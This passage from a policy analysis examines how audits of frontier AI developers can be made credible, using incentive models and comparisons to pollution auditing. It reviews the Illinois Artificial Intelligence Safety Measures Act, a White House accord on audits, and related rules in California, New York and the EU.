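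Random re-checks work even when every developer complies, because they test the auditor's work directly. If the client re-checks 20% of audits and always recognises a superficial one, the penalty for being caught must be at least 3/0.2 = 15 to deter carelessness. For an auditor who makes a profit of 1 per audit, that means losing 15 future contracts. If the fee rose to 6, the profit would double and losing eight contracts would be enough.

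*Restricted competition as a reward for public service* (1989) similarly argues that a government can keep taxpayers honest with few audits if auditors earn unusually high profits and it threatens to revoke the licences of those who help people evade tax. In the running example, a fee of 6 and re-checking one audit in five at a cost of 5 each would raise the cost of commitment from 4.3 to about 4.9 per developer, still far below 18.5.

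A re-check only works if the auditor can't guess the answer. In Gujarat, an auditor who hadn't measured a chimney's emissions couldn't know what a college would find when it re-checked them ten days later. In an AI audit, the expected answer is "the developer ran every test", and a careless auditor who writes this will usually agree with the re-check. Clients could require auditors to report details that only someone who opened the logs would know, such as how many runs crashed and when.

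Clients could also plant breaches. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designs a contract that makes monitors do their job even when looking takes effort and nobody else can see what they find. As Duflo and colleagues describe it, the person in charge changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. If a client planted 20 breaches over several years, a careful auditor who catches 80% of breaches would find about 16, while one who raised alarms at random would find about two.

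Planted breaches are less useful for improving an auditor who already tries. In two laboratory experiments, Chen and Howe added images that always contained a target, so people saw targets 44% of the time instead of 4%. In the more realistic experiment, people found more of the genuine targets but also raised more false alarms, and were no better at telling images with targets from those without. If planting raised an auditor's hit rate to 90% and its false-alarm rate to 20%, the group would still have to audit as many developers, and its average loss would rise from 4.3 to 7.1. Wolfe reports better results from a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback, and some evidence that this helps airport screeners.

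Planted breaches are also harder to arrange than re-checks. Planting a false entry in a developer's test logs requires help from the developer's staff, who might warn the auditor, and the client would have to remove the entry before anyone relied on it. Planted breaches therefore make most sense as an occasional test of the auditors and the re-checkers.

### What compulsion hides

A legal requirement is the simplest way to commit to audits, but it prevents companies from showing that they would choose to have one. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, studied what happened when the United Kingdom stopped requiring audits for many private companies. Companies that kept their audits had their accounts scrutinized as before, yet their credit ratings rose because they had now shown that they wanted an audit. Ratings fell for companies that gave up their audits,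 though Lennox and Pittman note that those companies had also lost the assurance an audit provides.

Requiring audits may also lower their quality. ProMarket's *Mandatory Audits Do Not Provide the Protection Governments Think They Do* summarises research by Breuer, Le and Vetter, who found that companies turn to lower-quality auditors when the government forces them to buy an audit. A developer that wants only a certificate has a reason to look for an auditor who won't look closely, as the factories in Gujarat did.

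Public re-checks may not help buyers spot such auditors. Lennox and Pittman studied the US body that inspects audit firms and found that the firms' clients don't see its inspection reports as a valuable signal of audit quality. The reports may still discipline auditors, but buyers would need another way to choose one.

Voluntary audits also have a commitment problem. Suppose 95 developers with safe models volunteer to have them audited, as does one of the five developers that know their models are unsafe. Then 1 in 96 volunteers, or 1.04%, has an unsafe model. This is below the 1.2% at which the group would act on an alarm, so the group would buy from every volunteer whatever the auditor reported. The other four developers with unsafe models would see this and volunteer too. The prospect of an audit can deter them only if they expect someone to act on the result.

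Combining mandatory and voluntary audits could keep some of the benefits of each. A law could require a basic audit of every developer, with fixed consequences if the audit raises an alarm, and let developers choose a deeper one. A company that chose to open its training data and internal decisions to an auditor would still reveal something by that choice, as long as a company with something to hide had more to lose by doing the same.

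## Do the current audit rules for AI developers supply that commitment?

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to have outside audits, and its requirement doesn't start until January 2028. Six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of December. Illinois commits developers to an audit every year but attaches only a small fine to a bad result, while the promise to the White House carries no penalty.

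Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text.

| | Illinois Act | White House accord |
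| --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs an audit | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year | The six companies that signed |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including its own framework | Whether the developer's controls work as intended |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer | The developer |
| What access the auditor gets | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | Not specified |
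| Who sees the report | The public and the state, with redactions | A committee of the developer's board |
| What follows a bad report | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the state sues and wins | The committee is to ensure that the company fixes the problem |

### Illinois audits a developer's promises

The Act applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, which the Act defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also follow their framework, and the auditor checks whether they did.

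*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act, but the Act itself limits the audit to section 10, which deals with frameworks. That section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to examine some of the developer's claims as well as its conduct. The audit doesn't cover the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

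The Act doesn't require the auditor to test any model. A framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing. A developer could therefore pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

A developer that breaks its own framework commits an offence. Levi and colleagues leave this out of their list of conduct that can lead to a fine, but section 25 of the Act includes it, along with failing to have an audit. Without that clause, an auditor could report that a developer had broken its framework, but the state could do nothing about it.

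But developers write these promises themselves. A developer that promised "appropriate testing" would give its auditor little to check. One that promised a specific test and later found it too slow could remove it from the framework if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Buyers can read about the change for free, so removing a test is at least harder to hide than skipping one.

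### The developer hires the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly let developers choose their own auditors, with some restrictions. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, which has to name everyone who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the auditor's methods.

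These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but the developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring the same firm the next year. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can stay. It also lacks the random assignment, central payment and surprise re-checks that made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more honestly.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full versions of anything the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may forbid notes or copies. These restrictions can protect model weights and trade secrets, but they also make the audit harder to re-check later.

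The Act also protects safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor, so staff may be guarded with the auditor unless they know other laws protect them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact only what it must to obey the law or to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It can't legally remove a passage just because it is embarrassing, but the state may struggle to tell when a developer has done so. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body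 has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the Attorney General could presumably ask a court for it during a lawsuit.

The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Developers must hire an auditor every year from January 2028, but the 30 days start only when they receive the report.

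### What the fines deter

Suppose an auditor examines the developer every year and has the same error rates as before, s = 0.8 and f = 0.1. If every alarm led to a fine of F, breaking a promise would raise the developer's expected fine by

(s − f)F = 0.7F.

With F at $1 million, fines alone therefore deter only breaches worth less than $0.7 million to the developer. For a developer with a previous violation, F rises to $3 million, which raises the limit to $2.1 million.

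These amounts are small for the companies involved. The smallest company that needs an audit has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the largest possible first fine. In the running example, breaking a promise is worth $2 million to the developer, so only the fine for a repeat offender would deter it, and only barely.

The calculation also assumes that the state always imposes the maximum fine, though the amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A court would probably reject some false alarms, which is fairer to innocent developers, but the Attorney General may fail to pursue some real breaches.

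| Assumption | Breaches deterred the first time | Breaches deterred after an earlier violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every alarm leads to the maximum fine | Up to $0.7 million | Up to $2.1 million |
| The state wins the maximum fine after half of all true alarms and no false ones | Up to $0.4 million | Up to $1.2 million |
| Vague promises make the auditor less accurate (s = 0.5, f = 0.2) | Up to $0.3 million | Up to $0.9 million |
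| Every alarm leads to the maximum fine and $10 million in other losses | Up to $7.7 million | Up to $9.1 million |

One breach might count as several violations. A developer that skipped a promised test and then claimed to have run it would have broken its framework and made a false statement about it. If a court treated these as a first and a subsequent violation, the fines could reach $4 million, enough to deter breaches worth up to $2.8 million.

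### Losses beyond the fine

The last row of the table uses the $10 million in damages and lost business from the running example. If losses are that large, more than nine-tenths of the deterrence for a first violation comes from customers and courts rather than from the fine. The requirement to publish the report may therefore be the most important part of the Illinois law.

The Act doesn't let members of the public sue over violations, but the law firm Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in other lawsuits or in regulators' investigations. For example, a lawyer for someone harmed by a model would want to know if an auditor had found that the developer skipped tests.

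How much business a developer loses depends on what buyers do with the report. The hospital group can read it for free, so expecting to learn nothing is no longer a reason to skip it. But the Act doesn't commit the group to acting on what it reads, so the breach rate would settle at about 1.23%, as with any free audit in the running example.

Adding a $1 million fine wouldn't lower the breach rate below 1.23%. Buyers would just have to act on about 19% of alarms, instead of 29%, to keep it there. A fine lowers the rate only if it is large enough to deter breaches without buyers' help. In this example that takes about $2.9 million, and only the fine for repeat offenders is that large.

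The same losses could also tempt a developer to refuse the audit. Suppose the fee is $500,000 and a bad report costs the developer $11 million, including the fine. A developer that had broken a promise would expect to lose 0.8 × 11 + 0.5 = $9.3 million by having the audit, and an innocent one would expect to lose 0.1 × 11 + 0.5 = $1.6 million. Both losses are larger than the maximum fine for a first failure to have an audit, which is $1 million.

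The deterrent to refusing an audit should be how customers would interpret a missing report. If they treated it like a bad report, refusing would cost the developer more than the audit. If they assumed that the developer had a dispute with its auditor over trade secrets, a company with something to hide could pay the fine and keep its customers. The fine for a second refusal could be $3 million, which should persuade an innocent developer to accept the audit but not a guilty one.

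### A promise to the White House

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

According to the text that webindia123 quotes, each company is to have four layers of checks:

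- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other people's systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

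The external auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", which leaves open whether the company intended them to do enough. When METR reviewed Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, it covered only 10% of activity. If Anthropic intended it to cover only that much, the control was operating as intended.

On 3 December, government officials and the companies agreed on dates. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* seems to give auditors a wider task. Each company is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls, which those auditors will check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

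A board committee at each company "will aim" to meet by 31 January to review the company's compliance with the accord. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The committees may therefore first meet before the audits are finished.

Anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, so a company that hadn't would at least be embarrassed. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the auditor looked carefully. The accord has no published report, fixed fee or re-check to give the auditor a reason to be careful.

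The accord also does little to deter companies from skipping tests. If the auditor found a skipped test and the board only made the company run it, the company would pay only for work it already owed and would keep whatever it gained by releasing the model early. The board could do more, such as dismissing the managers responsible or delaying the next model. Directors have their own reasons to want accurate information, since managers may hide problems from them and a disaster could destroy the company. The accord's audits may therefore be more useful to directors than to customers, who have no right to see the results.

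Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended it as "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

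From January 2027, the Illinois Act will allow fines for misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and in good faith. This might cover false claims about these audits, for example if a company falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls against biological weapons.

### California, New York and Europe

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish and follow frameworks much like those Illinois requires. Reports that New York requires a single audit appear to be wrong. Cooley says that neither state requires independent audits, and DLA Piper calls the Illinois requirement the only one of its kind in the US. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds "no analog in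 California or New York law".

Both states can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York can fine up to $3 million for later ones. Without audits, the state can learn of a breach only from an accident, a leak or the developer's own reports. If these expose one breach in ten, a $1 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $100,000 to the developer. A yearly audit, which Illinois requires, makes the same fine seven times as effective.

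The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for something closer to an audit of the model. Companies that sign the voluntary code agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, but the AI Act behind it allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 100 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

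Cooley notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines.

### Objections and replies

Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state laws that regulate AI developers. According to the Daily Herald, Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, replied that governments had made cars, electricity and air travel trustworthy by building safeguards, not by banning them or leaving them alone. The Illinois Act is more limited than air travel regulation. Regulators can ground an aircraft that fails an inspection, but the Act gives nobody the power to stop a release because of a bad audit.

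Another objection is that the audits call for subjective judgements. Cooley, which advises companies on such audits, says they involve complex questions about model safety and whether safeguards work. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is no settled national standard for what a frontier AI audit should contain. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied".

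This objection is much stronger for some questions than for others. An auditor needs little judgement to establish whether staff ran a named test on a particular version before release, but a lot to decide whether a safeguard against weapons development is adequate. Under the Illinois Act, auditors mainly assess whether the developer followed its framework, so the more specific the framework is, the less they should disagree. The auditor also has to explain any material deviation, which lets readers form their own view. But a developer that expects its auditor to be strict has a reason to write a vaguer framework, and the Act does little to prevent this.

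Cooley also warns that reports could serve as "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing a company's weaknesses. Exposing weaknesses is partly the purpose of a public audit, but it also gives companies a reason to hide more. In the running example, if regulators' use of the reports raised the cost of a bad report from $1 million to $11 million but concealment halved the hit rate to 0.4, a yearly audit would still deter breaches worth up to $3.3 million, compared with $0.7 million before.

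The White House accord is more open to the objection that nobody has defined independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to evaluate them, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit and publicise the favourable result. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited assessors. Still, the accord's quoted text calls the auditor "independent" without explaining the word.

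Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work. Illinois already requires some of this. Its ban on financial interests probably rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but may not rule out one that designed the developer's controls the year before. Stricter rules could raise fees by excluding some of the few capable auditors. Desai accepts that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

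One way to define independence is to license auditors. According to DLA Piper, two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". The draft would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" and require large frontier developers to hire one for their audits. Virginia has passed a law directing officials to study a similar system.

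The developer would still choose its auditor under the federal draft. But an auditor that could lose its licence for careless work would have more to lose than one client's fee, especially if the government re-checked some audits. Illinois's rules already allow the state to accept compliance with a federal law in their place, if that law requires equivalent audits and incident reports and aims to address catastrophic risk in a similar way.
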